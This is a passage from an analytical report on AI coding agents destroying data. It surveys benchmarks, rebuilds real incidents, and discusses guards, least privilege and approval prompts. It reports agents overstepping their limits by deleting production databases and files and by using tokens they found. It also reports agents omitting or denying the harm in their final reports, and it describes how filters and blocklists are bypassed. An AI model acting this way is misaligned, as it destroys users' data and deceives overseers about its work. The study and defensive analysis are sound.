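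However, SNARE is designed to provoke such behaviour. It gives more runs to the kinds of scenario in which the agent has already overstepped, and it adds one or two nudges to each scenario, which are extra text or files that push the agent towards overstepping. It also counts any run in which the agent unexpectedly added or removed a file, even if the user would have been happy with the change. Qu and colleagues call the result an elicitation rate and warn against reading it as the rate in everyday work. The extra runs seem to have mattered little, because the rate was slightly lower in the second half of the runs than in the first. The nudges and the broad counting rule are more likely reasons for the high rate.

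The difference between the two measures is easiest to see with the model held constant. These are the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside each product:

| Agent product | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, is the safest of the four in one test and by far the worst in the other. The first study attributes its low rate to its habit of asking before it continues. The second gives no specific reason for the high rate, but the rule about added and removed files probably contributes. SNARE's headline figure gives a nuisance such as a leftover scratch file the same weight as a deleted backup, which can be a disaster.

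In both studies, the harness mattered more than the model. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the choice of model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for 23%. But the studies' results for OpenHands conflict so completely that neither study is a good basis for choosing a product.

### Damage that a task score misses

Most coding benchmarks measure only whether the agent finished the job. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine programming tasks in copies of real projects and checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleting files without being asked to.

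On tasks that involved moving or deleting files, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the goal in 2% of cases, but in 12% it deleted a file that it should have kept. A benchmark that scored only the goal would have rated it nearly perfect. The 2% is approximate, because an AI judge decided whether the agent had met the goal, and the judge agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time. The deletion figure is more certain, because a program found the deletions by comparing lists of files. GPT-5 in smolagents, an open-source agent, made unrequested deletions in 24% of cases.

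In a typical task, the agent had to find and remove one file that did not belong in a folder. Agents often did not check which files the rest of the code used, and removed the wrong one. When the task was only to write code, agents almost never deleted anything unasked. Any overall rate of deletion therefore depends on how many clean-up tasks the tester includes.

Do and colleagues then tried some remedies on two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding careful rules to the prompt lowered unrequested deletions from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but raised them from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents. Combining rules with narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered deletions to 4.4% in OpenHands and 2.5% in smolagents. The benefit was limited because the agents could still use the shell or the general file editor. All the models in these tests date from 2025, so the exact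 percentages are probably out of date.

### Rebuilding real incidents with the cause removed

Invented scenarios cannot show whether the incidents in the news would happen again, or whether the reports blamed the right cause. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to find out. AI agents read an incident report and build an offline copy of the situation. They also build a matched control, a second copy that lacks only the hazard, which is the part of the environment that the report blames.

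In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, a user reports that an app's search function is broken, and the agent's standing instructions include a code freeze. The agent is likely to run the app's tests to check its repair. In the incident version, the tests use the same database as the live site and recreate one of its tables, so running them erases the production records. The project's documentation includes a note that the database is shared. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. If agents destroy records in the first version and never in the second, the shared database is the cause.

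For a given model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

*τ*<sub>*M*</sub> = Pr(harm | do(hazard present)) − Pr(harm | do(hazard removed))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of observing it. This matters because people who give an agent access to a live database may also be careless in other ways, and an ordinary comparison of accidents could not separate the effect of access from the effect of carelessness. The two versions differ only in that condition. The model runs several times in each, and the difference between the shares of harmful runs estimates *τ*<sub>*M*</sub>. A value above zero supports the report.

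Several checks guard against a rigged set-up. A deliberately reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control. A model from a different company checks each copy for pressure or hints that the report does not mention. A program inspects the files, records or messages at the end to decide whether harm occurred, without relying on what the agent says about them.

Wang and colleagues produced 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way and ran each of five models three times on each version. The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm when the hazard was present. With the hazard removed, the overall share was at most 1% for every model.

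| Model | All replications | No attacker | Prompt injection and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most striking case. It never fell for an attacker's hidden instructions in 138 runs, yet it caused harm in about a quarter of the runs that had no attacker in them. Resistance to manipulation evidently does not make a model careful. (The overall figures also include malicious add-ons that the user had installed, which fooled every model about half the time or more.)

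These percentages describe situations that had already gone wrong for somebody, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. ROGUE-AI's 89% reproduction rate also combines two rounds of tests. In the first, at least one of the five models caused the reported harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. In the second, older or weaker models reproduced 23 more, and another 16 succeeded after the researchers corrected the set-up, for instance by restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

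Harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for only 2%. All five models ran in the same simple harness, so this does not contradict the finding that harnesses matter. Repeated runs show the same pattern. GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the replications at least 30 times each. It caused harm in all 30 runs with a clean-up script that reached into the home directory, and in all 30 with a recursive deletion that followed links into other folders. It caused no harm in 60 runs of the Replit case or in 30 runs of the OpenClaw case.

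Some of the other models did worse on Replit, and about half of the runs across all five models wiped the records. To see whether real products behave differently, Wang and colleagues tested Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the destructive incidents, both without approval prompts. In nine of the ten, including the Replit and `terraform destroy` cases, neither product did any damage in three attempts. Both did damage every time in the tenth, which involves Apple's iCloud. iCloud can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder, confirms that the copies match, and deletes the originals. The same two models caused harm about as often in the researchers' own simple harness, so the products seem to have added little protection.

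### Why warnings worked better than rules

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues returned, for each model, to the 7 to 11 replications in which it had failed most reliably and changed one thing at a time. The ranges below run from the best of the five models to the worst.

| Change | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of equal length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
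| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| A safe method is available, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

The notes appeared after each tool output. In the Replit case, the most effective note was a warning that the tests would drop the production database. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs (2.5%), compared with 58% when the note included the fact but left the agent to work out the consequence.

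The agents mostly seem to have missed the danger. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, but it never named the hazard in its own text before acting. This also explains why repeating the rule did so little, since a rule against changing production data doesn't help when the agent thinks it is running a test.

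That explanation does not fit every model equally well. Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful runs at the harmful step and had the same model choose again with small edits. In 63 runs, harm fell by at least half when they removed the request for that step, or the pressure behind it, from the task. In 53, a warning had the same effect wherever they placed it, so the agent had probably not noticed the hazard. But in 42 runs the agent went ahead even with the warning directly in front of it, and 37 of those runs came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only 14 were slips that the model did not usually repeat.

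The result on warnings is encouraging, but it has a major limitation, because someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning. The researchers knew because they had put the hazard there. A database company can attach a standing warning to its delete command, and probably should. But nobody warned Grigorev's agent that the state file now described the real course platform, because nobody had noticed.

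About half of the replications also ran with defences, taken from the incident reports or from the fixes that companies had made. With a defence in place, harm fell to between 1% and 7% of runs, depending on the model. The defences differed a good deal in how well they held up:

- Checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions, credentials with limited powers and spending caps, let through 2% to 5%. When the researchers changed the form of the action but kept its effect, harm came back in 10% to 43% of runs. One check, for example, blocked the web addresses on a list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data from an address that was not on it.
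- Instructions and labels that tell the model what to distrust worked for three of the models. The other two still caused harm in more than a quarter of runs.
- Tracking where data came from and where it may go prevented all harm in the original versions and nearly all of it in the altered ones. It suits leaks better than deletions, since deleting a database does not send data anywhere.
- Confirmation by the user also prevented all harm, in 27 runs for each model.

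Confirmation scored perfectly because a simulated user approved exactly the actions the task called for. Grigorev, by contrast, saw that the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and let it. The researchers did not test an altered version against this defence either, so the score shows what confirmation could do with an ideal reviewer. For deletions, they advise keeping production credentials where the agent cannot use them, which would have helped both Lemkin and Crane.

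### Whether newer models do better

Newer models probably cause less damage of this kind, though how much less is unclear. Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard present. This covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a set-up error removed another 15. On the same 63, the five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of runs. The margin of error for the new model runs from 9% to 18%, so its rate is clearly lower than the worst of the earlier models' but may not be lower than the best. It handled the iCloud placeholders correctly. Only older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents, including a transfer of cryptocurrency worth $441,000, which also suggests that newer models do less harm.

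The laboratories' own tests also suggest improvement. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI found the model significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. These actions include data loss, unauthorized transactions and getting around controls. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 25% of the ROGUE-AI runs, which left much room for improvement.

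Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 behaved better in alignment tests than most earlier Claude models but still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what the user wants. According to its analysis of the model's internal workings, Mythos 5 is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, a warning may help less than it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, since the model already has the information. Anthropic describes agentic safety tests of the later Mythos 5.1 that cover malicious use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. A model could pass all of these tests and still delete the wrong folder while carrying out a harmless request.

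None of these results shows how often agents destroy data in ordinary use. Only the companies that run the agents know how many sessions there are, and even they may not hear about every loss. Agents also don't reliably report the harm they cause. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful ROGUE-AI runs.

Reconstructions also have limits. A second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and only 6 of its reconstructions gave the same result as the first versions on whether the incident repeated. Twelve replications never worked. Seven of those involved destructive actions or cloud operations, and they usually failed because the report described the command that caused the damage but little of what led up to it.

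Small tests also miss rare failures. If five models are tested three times each and none of the 15 runs causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20%. An agent that destroys something once in a thousand sessions would pass such a test more than 98% of the time, but a company that ran it for ten thousand sessions should expect about ten losses.

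## Why a boundary cannot tell useful permitted actions from harmful ones

When Crane's agent told Railway to delete a volume, the request contained a valid token and the volume's ID. A script that clears old test data could have sent a request of the same form. Abdelwahab says the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job automatically builds and tests software after each change).

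Railway's server had no information that distinguished the agent's request from a routine one. The same problem affects every guard, meaning any mechanism that allows or blocks an agent's actions, such as a command filter, a sandbox or a server's permission check. Building the guard more carefully doesn't help if the useful and harmful actions differ only in something the guard has no access to.

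### The projection argument

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give this argument a precise form. They treat an agent's work as a history *h*, a sequence of events that includes what the agent read, which tools it called, what changed as a result and who approved what. A guard *M* receives only part of the history, its projection, written *π*<sub>*M*</sub>(*h*). Two histories *h* and *h*′ are indistinguishable to the guard when

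*π*<sub>*M*</sub>(*h*) = *π*<sub>*M*</sub>(*h*′)

If *h* leads to a harmful effect and *h*′ to an acceptable one, the guard cannot reliably decide which effect to allow.

A guard's decision can depend only on its input, so if a harmful history and an acceptable one give it the same input, it must treat them the same way. Guessing doesn't help. If the guard blocks both histories with probability *p*, it lets the harmful one through with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly blocks the acceptable one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A stricter guard lets through fewer harmful histories but blocks more acceptable ones, and only more information can reduce the total error.

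Take an agent that runs this command:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE bookings"`

It connects to a database and deletes the table called `bookings`, with everything in it. The shell replaces `$DATABASE_URL` with the address of whichever database the current settings name. Here are three histories in which the agent runs it:

- **A.** The settings name the test database, and the agent is about to rebuild the test data.
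- **B.** An earlier step loaded the production settings by mistake, and the table holds the company's live bookings.
- **C.** The settings name the production database, as intended. The company moved its bookings to a new table last month and has asked the agent to remove the old one.

Only B is a disaster. Whether a guard can pick it out depends on the information it gets:

| Information the guard receives | Separates A from B? | Separates C from B? |
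|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | No | No |
| The text and the database address | Yes | No |
| The text, the address and a list of tables still in use | Yes | Usually |

The last entry includes the word "usually" because a table that no program uses may still hold records the company has to keep for its auditors. In Grigorev's case, too, the text of `terraform destroy` did not show what the command would delete.

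Sometimes harm comes from a combination of routine steps. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigates an outage by reading log files, summarizing them and preparing a message for the engineers on call. If the logs contain an access key and the summary repeats it, the message leaks the key. A guard that checks one tool call at a time has no record of where the text came from.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and tried existing types of defence on them. The defences stopped 14 before the harm became permanent, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. The researchers designed the workflows to expose gaps that their own system is meant to close, and they tested each type of defence alone on its own five workflows, whereas real products usually combine several types. The result confirms that the gaps exist but is poor evidence of how often they matter.

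Guards are still useful despite the projection argument. Adding the database address to the guard's input takes little effort and would prevent many accidents. B and C are the hard pair to tell apart because the difference between them is what the company wants, and often nobody has written that down where a program could check it.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

An older theorem sets a different kind of limit. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls work this way, as do most protections in operating systems. Let *q* be the monitor's test of whether a run of the program is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

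1. The policy applies *q* to each run separately, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had.
2. If *q* rejects the start of a run, it rejects every continuation too, so later steps cannot redeem a bad one.
3. If *q* rejects a run, it already rejects some finite initial part of it.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Roughly, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control is a safety property because the bad thing it forbids is an attempt at a prohibited operation.

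A ban on leaking secrets does not qualify, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of barring a program from sending messages after it has read a file. That rule would have prevented the key leak in the outage example, but it would also have blocked every harmless message to the engineers, because the agent has to read the logs before it can report anything. In the extreme case, a monitor can enforce any policy of this sort by letting nothing run.

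The second condition causes problems for agents because useful jobs often pass through a state that would be harmful if the agent stopped there. For example, an agent might repair a damaged table by deleting it and reloading it from a backup. A monitor can't count on the reload when deciding whether to allow the deletion, since the agent might crash or change its plan in between. If the rule is that the table must never be missing, the monitor has to block the repair at its first step. Mechanisms that can hold steps back and apply them together can allow more of these jobs than monitors that can only halt the program.

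Schneider's theorem does not rule out a monitor that prevents harmful deletions. "Never delete a table the principal wants to keep" is a safety property, since a violation is one identifiable step. But *q* is difficult to compute. Schneider's work assumes, as Basin (2012) states in a later refinement, that inspecting the sequence of system actions is enough to determine whether a run complies. That assumption generally fails for a policy about what somebody wants. Histories B and C end with the same action on the same database, so the monitor would need some record of the company's decision to tell them apart.

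### Filters that read text, and sandboxes that go by location

Schneider also warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Harnesses that filter shell commands have this problem on a large scale. Zhong and colleagues report that Codex comes with 120 filter rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and GitHub Copilot in the editor VS Code has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines. Even so, 52 of the 290 reports in their study involved a filter that checked a command's text but missed its effect.

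Commands don't correspond one-to-one with effects. A filter meant to prevent deletions has to cover `rm`, `unlink`, the delete option of `find`, Python's deletion function and many others. The same command can also do different things. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it does whatever the script says, and the filter doesn't examine the script. Rashidi cites tests of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands, of which 69% to 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

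In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Users complain about a missing permission because it blocks legitimate work, but a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until it causes damage. This is good advice, but a list of permitted commands provides only limited protection with a coding agent. To be useful, the agent needs access to a programming language, and a program can do almost anything the system allows.

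A sandbox avoids the problem of wording because it acts on a command's effect. A write outside the permitted folder fails whichever command attempts it. But the sandbox allows or blocks actions based on location, which is a rough guide to value. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their reports to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, some of which blocked test suites, software builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then typically offers to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and users who repeatedly see this offer tend to turn the sandbox off. Agents also deleted project files that the sandbox left writable.

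So the same sandbox can block actions the work requires and still allow actions that damage it. Delete protection, a setting in the editor Cursor, has a similar drawback. One user turned it off so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a legitimate reason to remove the duplicates, but the setting could not allow only those deletions.

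### The reply that permissions were too broad

A security engineer might object that the problem is simpler than this. Crane's agent was working in a test environment and should not have had a token that could delete production data. On this view, the remedy has been known for half a century and people failed to apply it.

The remedy is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Least privilege shrinks *P*, the set of permitted actions defined in the first section, in the hope that few harmful ones remain.

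For agents, the principle has several practical forms:

- **Short-lived credentials scoped to a task.** TianPan.co's *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* describes a service that issues a token when a task starts, with only the permissions the task needs and a lifetime of minutes. A permanent role, by contrast, tends to grow until it covers everything the agent has ever needed. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that goes further and withdraws a permission as soon as the relevant part of a task is finished.
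- **Separate production credentials.** The test environment contains only credentials for test systems, and production credentials stay where the agent cannot read them.
- **Deletion protection.** The server refuses to delete a protected resource, or keeps it recoverable for a while.
- **Limits on the number of items.** A single action, or all actions within an hour, may delete only so many files, rows or messages.

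GitHub's Copilot coding agent shows how well this can work. According to TianPan.co, it can push changes only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. Nobody depends on those branches until someone merges them.

PocketOS is a good test of the reply, because Crane describes the failure in enough detail to go through it step by step:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It settled on deleting a volume as the fix.
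3. It found a token in an unrelated file.
4. The token, meant for web domains, also worked for deleting volumes.
5. Railway's server accepted the deletion request without asking for confirmation.
6. The server deleted the volume immediately, along with the backups stored in it.

| Safeguard | Step affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production tokens out of the agent's reach | 3 | No deletion |
| Token that expires after the domain work | 3 | No deletion, unless the agent finds the token while it is still valid |
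| Token limited to domain operations | 4 | No deletion |
| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | 6 | An outage, but the data is recoverable |
| Limit on items per request | None | The database is lost |

The limit on items fails because a volume counts as one item, even if it holds a whole company's records. Such limits work better for files and mail, where the damage grows with the count. In one of Chen and colleagues' workflows, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but tried to delete a large number of files, and a numerical threshold caught it. An agent limited to *k* deletions per request can still delete *nk* items with *n* requests before anyone notices. An hourly limit is safer. If OpenClaw had been restricted to 20 deletions an hour, Yue would probably have lost about 20 emails on the way to her computer instead of more than 200. But a legitimate clean-up of 200 emails would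 then take ten hours.

None of the safeguards in the table affects the first two steps, so the agent would still have decided to delete a volume to fix a credential problem. With a token for the test environment, it might have deleted a test volume instead, which matters little if the test data is disposable.

Railway (2026) introduced its delay on deletions so that an "overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip", but the delay applies only to requests made to Railway. An agent with the database's own password can connect directly and empty every table without deleting the volume.

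The objection is right about PocketOS. Any of three fairly ordinary measures would probably have prevented the deletion, but nobody took them. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers he surveyed assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy. Safer defaults reduce the number of such errors. The summary of Railway's post on daily.dev mentions a new connection for agents that replaces long-lived tokens on disk with short-lived ones and has the user consent to a specific scope.

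### The confused deputy

The domain token also shows that an agent can use authority it received for one purpose, or merely found, to do something else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file.

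Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user named the billing file as the destination. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Extra checks on file names wouldn't have solved this, because users might legitimately want output in other directories, and the compiler's authors would have had to keep up with every sensitive file added later. The code was correct when they wrote it and became dangerous only when someone granted the compiler a new permission. The operating system's rules were also becoming too complicated. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open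 a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He favoured solving this with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user who could only type the billing file's name would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

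The request in the PocketOS case had the weakness Hardy describes. The volume ID identified the target and the token supplied the authority, but nothing linked the two. In a capability system, an agent assigned to the test environment would have held references only to test volumes, and the ID of a production volume would have given it no access. This works only if nobody leaves a capability for production in a file the agent can read, because a capability, like a token, works for whoever holds it.

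Unlike Hardy's compiler, which did what the user told it to do, Crane's agent decided on the deletion by itself. Capabilities can limit what a bad decision affects, but an agent that holds a capability can still use it badly.

### Rules against damage by authorized users

Banks and shops dealt with harmful insiders long before computers, since a cashier has to handle money to do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the "intruder" in a computer system may be an otherwise legitimate user. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built a security policy around such users. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their complaint that earlier work had concentrated on confidentiality, which the military needed, at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed. A company has to keep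 its books correct even when everyone who changes them is authorized to do so.

Clark and Wilson built their policy on three practices from accounting. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users can change important data only through programs that someone has certified to keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that records a payment changes two accounts by matching amounts, and no user can change just one. The system stores which user may run which program on which data, so a user's permission to use a file covers only specific operations on it.

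The second practice is separation of duties. One employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third approves the payment, so a false payment takes more than one dishonest person. Likewise, whoever certifies a program may not also run it. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended something similar, a lock that needs two keys, because no single accident or breach of trust would then be enough to open it. The third practice is an audit trail that allows someone to reconstruct what happened.

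These rules suit some agents very well. An agent that handles customer service for a car-rental firm needs to change and cancel bookings, but it doesn't need a general database connection. If it can only call a "cancel booking" program that keeps the old record and logs the change, it can't drop the bookings table. This limits the agent much more finely than giving it write access to the database would. Schneider makes the same point when he calls files and other operating-system objects a coarse basis for defining minimum access.

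The rules fit coding agents less well, because such an agent often writes the programs that Clark and Wilson wanted someone to certify. Under separation of duties, the agent could write a program that changes the database, but someone else would have to check it and run it. A second agent could do the checking, but if both run on the same model, they may overlook the same hazard, in which case the second agent's check adds little protection.

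Even a certified program can do harm when given the wrong input. "Cancel booking" leaves the records consistent even if it cancels the booking of a customer who is standing at the counter. Calling it for every booking in the system would be catastrophic, though the records would still be consistent and every cancellation documented.

### Work that narrow permissions do not fit

Least privilege assumes that someone can state what access a task needs before it begins, but nobody can do that for much of the work people give agents. An agent investigating an outage may find the cause in the code, a settings file, an expired certificate or the database, and its job is to find out which. Zhong and colleagues found rigid policies among the causes in 130 of the 290 reports they studied. Some policies were loose enough to permit the damage, and others blocked legitimate work until users turned the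 protection off.

The usual tools make it hard to correct a wrong guess about an agent's access partway through a task. A process running under Landlock, the Linux mechanism behind several agent sandboxes, can give up further rights but cannot regain them. With Docker, another common form of containment, changing which folders the agent can reach requires creating a new container. The agent could ask for more access as needed, but then a person has to judge each request.

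Other tasks require changing the valuable thing itself. When an agent converts a company's only bookings table to a new format, the worst case is losing the table. TianPan.co argues that each task has a definable worst case, "and it is small", but this one is large. Good engineers practise on a copy first, which helps, but eventually the agent or its principal has to change the real table. Even perfect least privilege, which blocks access to everything else, has to let the agent change the table, and that access is enough to destroy it.

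Grigorev's clean-up combined both difficulties. He wanted the duplicate servers and databases gone and the originals left alone. A permission covering only the duplicates would have required a list of them, and producing it was a large part of what he had asked the agent to do. A rule letting the agent delete only resources created that evening would have saved the course platform without such a list. But someone would have had to think of it during the clean-up, when Grigorev believed that the agent had already identified the duplicates.

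Yue had asked only for suggestions, so access that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected her inbox completely. Once she accepts the suggestions, though, the agent needs permission to delete mail to carry them out. In an ordinary mail account, that permission covers a signed contract as well as a newsletter.

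## Approval before the action

Yue could have told the contract from the newsletter if OpenClaw's harness had shown her each message and waited for her answer before deleting it. Such an approval step postpones the decision until the agent proposes a specific action, so nobody has to predict everything a task will need.

### From tool call to decision

The harness carries out the model's tool calls, so it can hold one back and send it to a decider for approval first. If the decider rejects the call, the model receives a refusal, often with a reason, and can look for another way to finish the task.

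The decider can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model that classifies the action, known as a permission classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses all three:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, along with specific commands that the user has listed.
2. Another rule allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
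3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.
4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the tools' output. Excluding the comments stops the agent from arguing for its own action, and excluding the output keeps an attacker's instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier also lacks what the agent has learned while working. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

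Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. For users who keep that default, a model now makes most of the decisions they used to make.

### Why people approve too much

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic count. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as the prompts repeat. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, though, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, but people also have many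 more reasons unrelated to safety to object to a plan.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it makes the classifier that it compared with these testers. The testers also had no data of their own at stake, so real users may well be more careful.

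The content of the prompts is probably another part of the explanation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues list uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a small script with an error check, an editing command and a search, along with an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command.

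A reviewer can also understand every word of a raw command and still miss its effects, as Grigorev did with `terraform destroy`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command deletes only the build folder. In the other, it deletes the source code and the Git history.

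Many users eventually stop answering prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. Supervising this way is reasonable for work that goes wrong gradually, but Crane's agent destroyed the database with a single call, so no one had a chance to interrupt it.

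Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear more such stories and approve more actions. The survey data are self-reported, and the sample is not representative.

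Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of code changes, approved destructive commands less often.

### Reviewers who know the task

People judge approval requests much better when they know what the agent is supposed to do and can easily tell from each request what will happen. Confirmation by an ideal simulated user prevented all harm in the ROGUE-AI tests. In OverEager-Bench, OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, overstepped least.

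In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

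Participants who approved or rejected every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. The 59.6% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from clearer prompts, a more familiar task or a shorter session.

Participants still approved 40.3% of the overreach, but some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they approved about 32%. Twelve approved permanently deleting the timesheet, which is harder to excuse.

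Two other groups in the experiment did worse. In one, a model screened the actions and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. It sent all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. In the other, participants wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach actions. It is unclear why writing rules would make people more lenient, but participants may have felt that the rules had already protected them.

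### How often permission classifiers are wrong

A classifier can fail by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic measured both for an early version of auto mode, using 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real actions in which Claude had been dangerously overeager.

| | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
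| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

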